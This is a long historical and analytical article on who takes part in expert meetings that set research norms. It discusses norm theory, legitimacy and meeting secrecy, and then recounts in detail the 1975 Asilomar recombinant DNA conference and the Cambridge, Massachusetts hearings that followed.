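# Who is invited to set norms for AI research: participation in expert meetings on AI risk, from 1975 to 2026

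## How an expert meeting comes to speak for a field

An expert convening is a meeting of selected specialists who try to agree on findings, principles or rules for their field. The convenor, the person or body that calls the meeting, sets the agenda and decides whom to invite. Most such meetings are about routine matters, such as how doctors should treat a particular complication, but a few are about whether researchers should limit their own work because of the harm it might do. When researchers set such limits before, or instead of, an outside regulator, this is called scientific self-governance.

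In the best-known example, about 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). AI researchers have since copied this kind of meeting several times. The Future of Life Institute's 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* came out of a conference in January 2017. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, describes its gatherings as "leading, invite-only conferences with AI experts".

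A few dozen guests at these meetings have sometimes ended up speaking for a whole field, though nobody elected them and most of the researchers who would be affected by the results did not attend.

### Norms, rules and laws

An expert meeting cannot compel anybody. At best, its organisers can start a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as what a good doctor or a responsible government does. A norm has no legal force, but people who break one meet disapproval, so they tend to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the United States, whose officials kept giving reasons for using land mines in South Korea, which they would not have needed to do without a norm against mines.

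A rule, unlike a norm, is a written requirement of an institution that can penalise the people under it. For example, a funder can withdraw a grant and a journal can reject a paper. Laws are enforced by the courts and the police. In practice, norms, rules and laws overlap, since most laws rest on a shared expectation that people will follow them. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore 2017) notes that lawyers trying to stop file sharing have run into difficulty because that expectation is missing.

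Much of what expert meetings publish is not yet a norm. Duck of Minerva's *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?* (2019), a post on a blog about world politics, gives a three-part test in which a norm must carry a sense of "ought", specify an actor and a behaviour, and be shared by a community. "Research should benefit humanity" fails because it specifies neither an actor nor a behaviour. "Laboratory heads do not start this experiment before a safety committee has seen the plan" has the right form. Finnemore calls the vaguer statements principles, and she thinks their vagueness is part of their appeal. People can agree on a principle while staying vague about who has to do what, whereas a norm prompts others to check whether the named actor has complied.

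An announced norm becomes an actual norm only when other people come to believe that it applies to them. The American government spent years saying that states should not steal commercial secrets by hacking, but according to Finnemore, a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other large economies signed on. The same is true of a statement that a hundred scientists draft over a long weekend.

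Researchers can agree on a moratorium, a temporary halt to a kind of research. The biologists of 1975 had already stopped some of their experiments voluntarily, six months before they met. Such a halt lasts only as long as researchers respect it. A more lasting agreement requires uptake, which means that a body with the power to enforce it, such as a funder, regulator or legislature, adopts it. Many professional norms in computer security began as best practice, and legislators later wrote them into law.

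### The convenor's five choices

Before anyone speaks, the convenor has made several decisions that affect what the meeting can conclude. Some evidence about these decisions comes from medicine, where panels of clinicians regularly write treatment guidelines and researchers have compared what different panels recommend.

*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman, 2006), a review for the World Health Organization, concluded that the choice of whom to invite to a panel affects its advice. Specialists were more likely than others to recommend the techniques of their own specialty, and clinicians who performed a procedure were readier to call it appropriate. Which individuals sat on a panel seemed to matter less, though few studies had examined this. If that is right, a convenor shapes the outcome more by leaving out a whole profession than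 by choosing one professor over another. NICE, the British body that writes clinical guidelines, has gone unusually far to limit the influence of invited experts. They can join the discussion, but they cannot vote or help settle the final wording. Fretheim and colleagues found no comparable studies even for public health, so extending these findings to meetings about the risks of research takes some guesswork, though researchers seem unlikely to judge their own experiments more strictly than surgeons judge their own operations.

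The convenor also sets the scope, which is the list of risks and questions the meeting will discuss. Guests rarely answer a question that is not on the agenda, and outsiders may take their silence to mean that there is no problem. The venue can also shape the scope without anyone intending it. When governments wanted norms for internet surveillance tools, they used the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement with roots in Cold War security policy. Finnemore reports that many critics think the resulting norms favoured security concerns over the needs of researchers who respond to cyber attacks. NICE asks outside groups to comment on the draft scope of a guideline before the work starts. A convenor of scientists can do the same, though this delays the meeting somewhat.

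Confidentiality also affects how freely people talk and how much outsiders can check. Many meetings use the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. As Chatham House words it, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, where that person works, or who else took part. Read strictly, the last restriction keeps the guest list secret, so outsiders cannot tell which companies or disciplines were represented.

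A decision rule is how a meeting determines whether its guests agree. If 15 of 20 guests favour a statement, it passes easily by simple majority and just meets a 75% threshold, but fails a 90% threshold, which requires 18 votes. Some organisers do not count votes and rely on their own judgement of what the guests think.

Research on the Delphi method shows how widely definitions of consensus can vary. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers a questionnaire at least twice and sees the group's answers in between. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that the threshold for "consensus" ranged from 20% to 100% agreement in one review, though most reviews found thresholds of 60% or more. In one review, nearly nine in ten studies had defined consensus in advance, but in three others fewer than half had. A convenor who sets the threshold after seeing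 the votes can largely decide whether the panel reached consensus.

Even when the threshold for consensus is fixed beforehand, the result can depend on the rating scale and on whether participants are told that a majority agrees. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) describes an experiment that compared rating scales of three, five and nine points, all with a cut-off of 75%. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, because the experimenters had counted different numbers of points on each scale as agreement. In another experiment, participants who learned that more than 75% of the group agreed became more likely to move towards the group's view.

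Finally, what a statement needs to contain depends on whom it addresses. When writing for fellow researchers, participants can assume technical knowledge and ask for changes in laboratory habits, but a statement for legislators has to contain something they could put into a law. Doing both in one statement is hard. Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues, who studied how scientific advice reached the managers of water, farming and fisheries, argue that such advice has to be relevant, credible and legitimate to several audiences at once, and that strengthening one of these qualities can weaken another. A text full of caveats may persuade specialists but be useless to a minister. If a text names no addressee, everyone can assume it is meant for somebody else.

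### Two reasons to accept a result

Someone who was not at the meeting can have two different reasons to accept its result. The result may be likely to be right because the people present know the subject, or it may be fair because the people it affects had a say.

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) distinguishes two reasons why decisions deserve obedience, a distinction Scharpf first made in 1970. Decisions have input legitimacy when they come from the preferences of those who must obey them, which Scharpf connects to Abraham Lincoln's phrase "government by the people". They have output legitimacy, or "government for the people", when they serve the common interest and solve problems that people cannot solve alone. Scharpf was writing about governments, but the terms suit expert meetings well enough. A convenor who points to the distinguished guests is appealing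 to output legitimacy, while a critic who asks why the people affected were not invited is appealing to input legitimacy.

The rule that best protects people's health may not be the one they consent to, as an invented case shows. Twelve virologists meet to decide how far from houses a farm may spray a modified virus that kills locusts. They settle on 300 metres, and at that distance nobody falls ill. But nobody has asked the villagers, who keep bees and want no spraying at all because buyers will avoid their honey whatever the virologists have found. The next year the district invites everyone in the valley to vote on the distance. By then the spraying programme pays a fee for each field that takes part. A large majority chooses 50 metres, and several people fall ill.

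Consensus does not remove the difficulty. Scharpf rates it highly on the input side, since people who have agreed to something can hardly complain about it afterwards, but he warns that the search for consensus may block any effective solution where interests diverge. He is also describing agreement among the people affected, whereas twelve virologists who agree unanimously at an expert meeting have consented only for themselves.

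Scholars disagree about which ground should weigh more. Some of Scharpf's colleagues objected that ranking output equal with input falsified the democratic principle. Scharpf later wrote that he would now go further and put output first, since people need government to deal with problems they cannot handle alone. The philosopher Estlund, by contrast, grants in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this entitles them to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than the patient, yet the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

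Estlund does not think fairness is enough either. If it were, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since nobody has more influence than anyone else over how the coin lands. His model is the jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because it comes from a procedure that tends to get things right and that people with very different outlooks can accept. An expert meeting may well tend to get things right, but wide acceptance is harder to achieve because the people who would have to accept the procedure often know little about it. Estlund's question also becomes more pressing as a meeting's advice is adopted. Researchers can ignore advice they dislike, but once a funder makes it a condition of every grant, people who were never invited to the meeting have to comply.

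The output argument has its own weakness, since knowing a subject does not guarantee good judgement about it. Fretheim and colleagues cite a study in which experts' recommendations for treating heart attacks, published in textbooks and leading journals, often disagreed with the pooled results of clinical trials. In another study they cite, people with more expertise tended to have stronger prior opinions, spend less time reviewing the evidence and use less systematic methods. These findings suggest that an impressive guest list is weak evidence of good judgement unless the guests also reviewed the evidence systematically, though they do not show that laypeople would be better judges of a heart drug.

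### Why organisers close the door

Organisers usually keep a meeting small and private because they want candour, and the practice has respectable precedents. James Madison thought secrecy had been critical to the success of the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1993 that his committee on interest rates could not work properly if members feared that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would become public.

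Greenspan lost that argument. Staff had taped the committee's meetings for years, and members believed the tapes were erased, but in October 1993 it emerged that transcripts of all the meetings survived. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish them and, soon afterwards, to publish all future transcripts after five years. This gave researchers something close to an experiment, because they could compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

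Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied the years 1989 to 1997 and found that members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after the change. Their votes, which had been public all along, showed no such shift. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, analyzed the transcripts with software that sorts speech by topic. They too found stiffer meetings, with more scripted remarks and less back-and-forth, and newer members in particular used less dissenting language when discussing policy. But the newcomers also came better prepared. They brought more figures and covered more topics when the committee discussed the economy, and their colleagues, especially Greenspan, took up more of what they said. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation was at least as important as the loss in frankness.

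So meeting in private probably makes participants more candid but somewhat less well prepared. It is uncertain how far this applies to a one-off meeting of scientists. A central bank committee has a legal mandate, and it publishes its votes, so outsiders could always see what it had decided and who had dissented, even when they could not hear the discussion. Many expert meetings have no legal mandate and publish no votes.

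Speed and technical depth are the other usual reasons. Specialists who share a vocabulary can start on the hard part straight away. *Consensus on managing delayed methotrexate elimination in high-dose therapy*, a set of recommendations on a cancer drug, comes from thirteen doctors who kept their panel small so that discussion would stay focused and the rounds manageable. Research reviewed by Fretheim and colleagues partly supports this choice, since it found that a group's judgements become much less reliable below about six members and improve only slowly above about twelve. According to Schifano and Niederberger, homogeneous panels also reach consensus on more points than mixed ones.

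A uniform group's quick agreement also has a drawback, because an absent group would have contested some of the points. Such absences are common. Of the 287 health studies that Schifano and Niederberger examined, only about a quarter had patients or other affected people on the panel, even though everyone in that field knows who the patients are. With a new technology, it is often unclear who will be affected, which makes it easier to invite nobody on their behalf. One remedy is a citizens' panel, a group of lay people, usually picked by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. It adds to the input side but takes time and money.

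Privacy also makes a meeting harder for outsiders to trust. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Schmidt (2010) argues that input and output are not enough to judge legitimacy, and adds "throughput", meaning how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process is. A closed meeting starts at a disadvantage on this standard, though it may be able to overcome it. *Secret Government* (2021) defends secret deliberation among legislators, but only where outsiders can hold them to account and where the selection of participants follows a particular design. Legislators answer to voters, whereas the guests at an expert meeting answer, if to anyone, to the convenor who invited them.

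## The 1975 recombinant DNA meeting: who was asked, what was discussed and how it was decided

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, made the final decision on who attended the Asilomar meeting in February 1975. He also chaired the organising committee and ran the final vote. The concern that led to the meeting began with an experiment planned in his laboratory.

### A telephone call and a half-hour vote

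Berg studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and wanted to know whether it could carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. Janet Mertz, his graduate student, planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy them. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that gut bacteria carrying a cancer gene could spread among people, and he telephoned Berg to object. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg at first dismissed the objection. He then consulted colleagues, and within a few months he had dropped Mertz's experiment.

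Pollack was thinking about disease, but others had wider concerns. Mertz had taken a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the possible uses of gene manipulation in medicine, eugenics and war. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that she came to think society, rather than scientists alone, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit. That same summer, Berg presented his plans at a school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued until midnight about human engineering and behaviour control. The journalist John Lear, quoted by Cobb, wrote that Berg would rather have talked about health hazards but could hardly make himself heard. At the meetings Berg later organised, health hazards took up nearly the whole agenda.

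The first of these, in January 1973, was also at Asilomar. Pollack and two colleagues proposed names, and Berg settled the list of about 100 biomedical scientists, almost all American. The organisers did not invite the press, though they published the proceedings. The participants reviewed the evidence that laboratory viruses might cause human cancer and found no proven case. They also argued about money, since safer laboratories would leave less of it for research. Francis Black of Yale said that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the lives a cancer cure would save. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, answered that the dead might be people who had nothing to do with the work and would get none of the credit. Yi says the meeting was about the risks of recombinant DNA research with tumour viruses, but Fredrickson found no mention of such experiments in the proceedings.

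Five months later, at a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an experiment he had done with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They had used an enzyme to cut two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to one another, and had joined the pieces. The enzyme leaves "sticky" ends, so a researcher can join any two pieces of DNA that it has cut, whatever species they come from. Two scientists from Cambridge asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the dangers, and the chairs set aside about half an hour on the last morning. The participants who were still there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the problem, and to publish the request.

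### The moratorium of July 1974

The academy asked Singer who should lead the committee, and she suggested Berg. In April 1974 he met for one day at MIT with six colleagues he had chosen. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments, and the group decided to do roughly that.

Cohen, whose technique was at issue, had asked to join the group, but Berg had turned him down, reportedly because he wanted people who worked on cancer. When Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had attended, he worried that the group would restrict his research specifically, and he threatened to write his own letter. Berg then asked him to sign the committee's text, and later added Boyer and two more Stanford scientists, bringing the signatures to eleven. The academy's president, Philip Handler, did not want the text to look like a private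 letter, so the academy made the group an official committee about a month after it had met. The academy's reviewers seem to have helped turn a draft that focused on the signers' own sacrifice into an appeal to all scientists.

In the letter, published in July 1974, the signers asked researchers worldwide to join them in a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. The first was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins when they did not already have it. The second was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA, which might spread it to bacteria in people. The signers also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists" early in 1975. They admitted they were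 acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

*Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017), a set of lecture slides by one of the signers, reports that nobody is known to have broken the moratorium except in the Soviet Union. The moratorium was fairly narrow. Most work with recombinant DNA was still allowed, though the signers urged caution with animal genes. Even so, some Europeans were suspicious. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Zurich biologist, Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were setting up "a closed shop". The colleague said that the Americans had obtained the first interesting results and would probably carry on while keeping everyone else out. In Britain, *Nature* dropped a word from the letter, and Ephraim Anderson, a specialist in gut infections, got the impression that the Americans had banned research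 he had been doing for years.

### Berg's list

Other countries were unlikely to follow the advice of a meeting made up only of Americans. Berg wrote in September 1974 that he was "desperately" short of organisers from Europe, and he invited two. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Cambridge, accepted and became one of the most influential people at the meeting. Niels Jerne, who chaired the council of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading researchers, eventually accepted but took no part. He told Berg afterwards that he had been ill, but Cobb cites an EMBO official who remembered Jerne saying that the whole thing was wrong. EMBO helped to publicise the meeting among its members, and European governments contributed about $6,000 for travel.

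Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they had limited attendance so that the analysis of the risks would be frank and searching. They invited people chosen by the chairs of the scientific sessions, people doing or considering recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help assess the hazards. They did not ask for official representatives of governments or scientific bodies, although they told many of these organisations whom they had invited. Berg took suggestions but decided the final list himself. According to Cobb, historians have not yet studied how he made it, so it is usually impossible to say whether someone who did not attend had declined, been forgotten or been unwelcome.

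Fredrickson's list of participants shows roughly whom these criteria selected. Most of the guests came from universities and public research institutes, and a few worked for companies, among them Merck and General Electric. Several worked for the NIH or the National Science Foundation, which were paying for the meeting. Nobody came from a trade union or an environmental group. Neither Pollack nor Mertz is on the list, even though their conversation at Cold Spring Harbor had started the process. One of the French guests, Philippe Kourilsky, later regretted the absence of ecologists with a global view. Anderson complained that hardly anyone present had handled dangerous germs. On the second morning he asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they probably had too little.

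The sources give several totals:

| Source | Total | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Fredrickson, main text | about 150, plus press | about 90 invited from the United States and 60 from 12 other countries; 16 journalists |
| Fredrickson, list of names | 160 | 91 from the United States or on the organising committee, 53 others from abroad, 16 journalists |
| Berg and colleagues | 155 | 83 from the United States, 51 from abroad, 21 from the news media |
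| Baltimore | about 140 | includes 16 reporters |
| Time | just over 152 | 134 scientists, 18 reporters and "a handful" of lawyers |

The *Time* figures come from *Doomsday*, a 1977 report in the magazine. Most of the disagreement probably comes from who counted as a participant. Some totals include journalists and others don't. Fredrickson's rounder figures are for people invited, some of whom may not have come. Without journalists, the specific counts range from 134 to 144 people, between a third and two-fifths of them from outside the United States.

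The journalists had to promise to file no stories until the meeting was over. All sixteen on Fredrickson's list accepted, including reporters from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *Rolling Stone*. The organisers taped the sessions for an archive and told speakers they could have the recorder turned off, but nobody asked for this. They let reporters make their own recordings to help them write, but did not allow them to broadcast the recordings. These rules were a compromise between an open and a closed meeting, because scientists could change their minds during the week without press coverage the next day, and outsiders could later find out who had said what. The embargo also meant that the public could not respond to a proposal before the participants had voted on it.

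### What might escape, and how to keep it in

Nearly all the scheduled time went to biology. Three working groups had each been asked to prepare a report on one area: plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria, animal viruses, and the genes of animals and plants. David Baltimore of MIT, who opened the meeting, told participants that the hazards mattered more that week than the benefits, and that if they could not agree there was nobody else to turn to.

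The basic fear was that a harmless bacterium would acquire a harmful gene, escape from the laboratory and multiply. The group on animal and plant genes listed three ways this could go wrong. The new gene might make the bacterium produce a poison, make it better at causing disease or able to live in new places, or spread from the bacterium into a plant or an animal. The group worried most about "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher chops up all the DNA of an animal and puts the fragments into bacteria without knowing what each one does. Some fragments of mammalian DNA might contain dormant viruses that could infect people.

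Nobody could say how likely any of this was. Most laboratories used *E. coli* K-12, a strain descended from bacteria taken from a patient in the 1920s. Anderson and another British scientist presented evidence that it was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid group had also made calculations of this kind, but its report was too long for most people to absorb in the time available. People were also afraid to do the experiments that would have settled the question.

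Specialists in one field also suspected that people from another would restrict their work. The plasmid group proposed detailed controls, which several listeners disliked. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, feared that the recommendations would become law. Watson, who had signed the moratorium letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without such controls, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The virus group had misunderstood the timetable and wrote its one-page draft after dinner on the night before the meeting. All but one of its members thought that the existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses were enough for most experiments. Andrew Lewis of the NIH added a one-page dissent asking researchers to wait for safer carriers of DNA. A day later the whole group signed a revised report that was closer to his view.

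By then the idea of safer carriers had caught on. Until the second afternoon, most of the discussion had been about physical containment, keeping organisms inside the laboratory with equipment and careful habits. Brenner argued for adding biological containment, in which researchers weaken the bacteria, and the plasmids or viruses that carry the new DNA, so that they cannot survive outside the laboratory, even if a technician spills them or carries them home in the gut. That night, specialists on bacterial viruses stayed up late and designed a weakened carrier on paper. People who had been arguing about which experiments to forbid now had a technical problem to work on, and many of them had the skills to solve it.

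Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, built the final recommendations on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and expected to raise or lower them as evidence came in. They set out four levels:

| Level | Typical experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
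|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff access only, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | Existing strains, until safer ones are available |
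| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, low air pressure so that air flows in and not out | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could lead to severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, a shower on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Strains that have passed rigorous tests |

The participants ended the general pause but kept a moratorium on some experiments, even for laboratories with the best equipment then available. These experiments involved DNA from highly dangerous germs, toxin genes, or batches of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

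### Weapons, human genes and patents

The organisers openly kept biological weapons off the agenda. Baltimore told the participants on the first morning that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question". The plasmid group, whose member Richard Novick campaigned against biological weapons, had just raised the issue. Its report called for an international treaty to prohibit genetically altered organisms for any military purpose, and the group wanted the final declaration to include this call.

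The organisers left out the group's clause on weapons. Cobb draws on the historian Susan Wright, who listened to the tapes of the last session and heard participants repeatedly trying to add that some experiments were too dangerous for anyone ever to do. Berg and Baltimore resisted. Baltimore explained that the organisers had omitted the weapons clause deliberately, because people at the meeting disagreed about whether this was a practical matter or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg then offered a softer sentence, saying that some experiments should not go ahead with any containment available "today", and it passed with few objections. Readers could take it as a permanent ban or as a delay until better equipment was available.

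There was some reason to leave biological weapons to governments, because a treaty against them, the Biological Weapons Convention, already existed and came into force on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But Baltimore learned only after the meeting, from an American arms-control official, that the treaty also covered the development of new weapons. Matthew Meselson of Harvard, an expert on both bacterial genetics and biological warfare, could presumably have told the participants this, but he was not there, and Cobb found no sign that Berg had considered inviting him. The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, which had begun a programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA before the meeting.

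The alteration of human genes was also off the agenda. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that newspapers and medical magazines had already been discussing "human genetic engineering" for several years. Baltimore later said that the organisers had left this question for the future, along with weapons, and summed up the meeting as "Science ruled." In the organisers' defence, nobody could yet have used the technique to alter a person's genes, whereas a laboratory accident was already possible. The narrow scope also made it possible to reach agreement in three and a half days. But these reasons do not show that the other questions could wait for another meeting of the same kind, and nobody had arranged one.

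The organisers held no session on commercial use, which is harder to dismiss as a distant prospect. Yi reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium and three months before the meeting. The inventors were to be Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the moratorium letter and spoke at Asilomar. Berg knew about the application and had reservations about patenting academic work. People had also already talked publicly about using bacteria to produce insulin. In the summary statement, the organisers said only that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems in the longer term. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Cohen or Boyer let the patent affect their views on safety, and Cohen voted against the statement. But some of the participants deciding how fast the technique should develop stood to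 gain from it, and no time was set aside to discuss that.

### The letter from Science for the People

On the third morning someone handed out copies of Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues' *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*. It came from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists concerned with how society uses research. The nine signers were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University. One of them, Ethan Signer, had taught the course that influenced Mertz. They wrote that decisions about the research "must not be made without public participation" and that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger part in the decisions.

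The meeting never formally discussed the letter, and the morning's scientific talks went ahead. Brenner said a year later that most people had read the letter and thrown it away. He thought the absence of the group's members was a serious loss. He also said that the real discussion had been among "pretty old people", while the graduate students kept quiet.

Berg had tried to include at least one critic. He invited Jonathan Beckwith, one of the signers, who did not come. Another signer, Jonathan King, said afterwards that it would have been "a set-up" to have one left-winger among a hundred and fifty people. He had a point, because one person could not have changed the agenda or the vote, but the organisers could have told the public that their critics had taken part. Lewis had also been alone, in the virus group, and the other members had moved towards his position. But he was arguing about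 which carriers to use, whereas Beckwith would have questioned whether the people in the room had any right to decide. Science for the People's *Gene Implantation*, written after the meeting, complained that the scientists had claimed to act for the public's welfare without informing or consulting it.

### The lawyers' evening

The organisers invited four lawyers. Harold Green spoke on the first afternoon, praised the moratorium and predicted that the government would eventually make the policy. The other three spoke on Wednesday evening, a few hours before the organisers had to produce a statement. Daniel Singer, who was married to Maxine Singer and had put the panel together, told the scientists that the public was paying for their research and would want a say in it. Alexander Capron said much the same and added that some regulation was necessary.

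Roger Dworkin then explained how people could sue the scientists. A technician who fell ill might sue the head of the laboratory, and if a dangerous organism infected people outside, the claims could be enormous. He mentioned in passing that the Secretary of Labor, who was responsible for workplace safety, might turn out to have the final say over their laboratories. This alarmed them a good deal, and it came up several more times that evening.

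Fredrickson thinks that the lawyers' talks united the scientists, who now wanted to show that they could finish what they had started. Time called the evening a "calculated shock treatment" and reported that it had worked. The talks probably did help, because a negligence case depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a laboratory head who had followed rules agreed by the leading people in the field would have a better defence than one who had followed none. Scientists who disagreed about the biology therefore had a reason to agree on some rules. But the talks don't fully explain the agreement, since a statement was already planned. The official programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), reserved Thursday morning for "Discussion and adoption of conference statement", and Baltimore had told everyone on Monday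 to expect a draft.

### The last morning

The organising committee stayed up most of the night writing a provisional statement in six sections, and each participant had a copy by 8:30 a.m. on Thursday, 27 February. Berg had until noon to get it approved. He had admitted on Monday that the organisers had no experience of reaching a decision in such a group, and they had not announced what share of the participants would have to agree.

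People immediately asked how they could change the wording. When someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, Berg said he preferred something more informal. Brenner pressed for a decision by proposing a test of opinion on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone raised their hands, and the mood improved. Berg then declared general agreement on the next point, that some experiments should go ahead and others should not, and it passed without a count.

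Participants disagreed more about the details, including which experiments belonged at which level of containment, and many tried to amend the definitions of hazard from the floor. One man shouted that the committee had "prostituted" his working group's report. Berg allowed a show of hands when he thought it would help and otherwise gauged opinion in the room himself.

When the first lunch bell rang, Berg asked who was in favour of the text as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something whose wording he had not seen. Berg then asked who was against, and observers counted four or five hands, including those of Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Waclaw Szybalski and Kourilsky later said that they had also voted against it, which would make five if they remembered correctly. No exact count of the votes in favour seems to survive.

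The vote was lopsided enough to pass any threshold that expert panels normally use, but it is less clear how much the participants had agreed to. Anderson, one of the sharpest critics at the meeting, told Fredrickson years later that he had voted yes "because I hadn't had time to consider all the issues" and so could not be wholly negative. The organisers were also free to rewrite the text afterwards in the light of the votes and written comments. They removed the fifth section, on how to check that laboratories complied, because the participants had not discussed it and it applied mainly to American institutions. According to Berg and colleagues, the organisers instead attached a possible monitoring scheme to their own report as an appendix.

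The reporters could now publish, and most of them were respectful, though a public controversy followed within months. On 28 February, the next day, the new NIH committee held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. It could act this quickly because the scientists had asked for the committee seven months earlier, in the moratorium letter, and the NIH had been involved throughout. The NIH had helped to pay for the conference and had sent an observer to the planning meeting. The organisers finished the revised version in April, and *Science* published it in June. Handler remarked that they had written it "only to the cognoscenti in the field", but this mattered little to the NIH committee, whose members could follow the technical language.

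The interim rules applied only to research funded by the US federal government. A drug company that financed its own experiments could ignore them, and so could a laboratory abroad unless its government or funder chose to adopt them.

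## Politicians and residents take up the question, 1975 to 1982

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, chair of the Senate's health subcommittee, held a hearing on recombinant DNA on 22 April 1975, less than two months after the Asilomar vote. The official record, the Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee's *Genetic engineering 1975* (1975), gives the topic as the "relationship of free society and its scientific community", which is much broader than laboratory accidents. Kennedy's best-known objection was that the scientists had consulted nobody else about starting or ending the moratorium.

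The objection was largely fair, and it also applied to the NIH committee that was turning the Asilomar statement into permanent guidelines. Its members were mainly biomedical researchers. David Hogness of Stanford, who led the subcommittee drafting the guidelines, was himself doing shotgun experiments on fruit-fly DNA. Time quoted a critic who compared the scientists to arsonists setting up "their own fire brigade".

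The NIH asked for public comments on the draft guidelines. Kennedy later wrote to Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, that he was pleased to see people from outside science involved. He also wanted all researchers to follow the guidelines, including those whom the NIH did not fund. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a separate EK scale for weakened bacteria. The NIH released them on 23 June 1976, the same day that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether to allow the research.

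### Harvard's new laboratory

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at P3, the second-strictest containment level, in its biology building. The city required a public meeting, and in February 1976 the university advertised one in the classified section of a local paper without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). Residents found out about the plan largely because scientists disagreed among themselves. Several Harvard biologists opposed it, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the university's internal review. In June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly paper, ran a cover story about the plan, which one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed.

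Vellucci had been picking fights with Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to relieve the parking shortage. He also had more serious reasons, as his supporters lived near factories in East Cambridge and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

The first hearing, on 23 June, began with high-school students singing "This Land Is Your Land". MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were lay people who did not know the abbreviations. He asked why the work could not be done in a P4 laboratory in some unpopulated part of the country. Cambridge Day, a local news site, recounts that when people asked whether there was zero risk, the scientists answered in probabilities, which was poorly received. The voluntary moratorium also weakened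 the scientists' case, because some residents took it as an admission that the work was dangerous.

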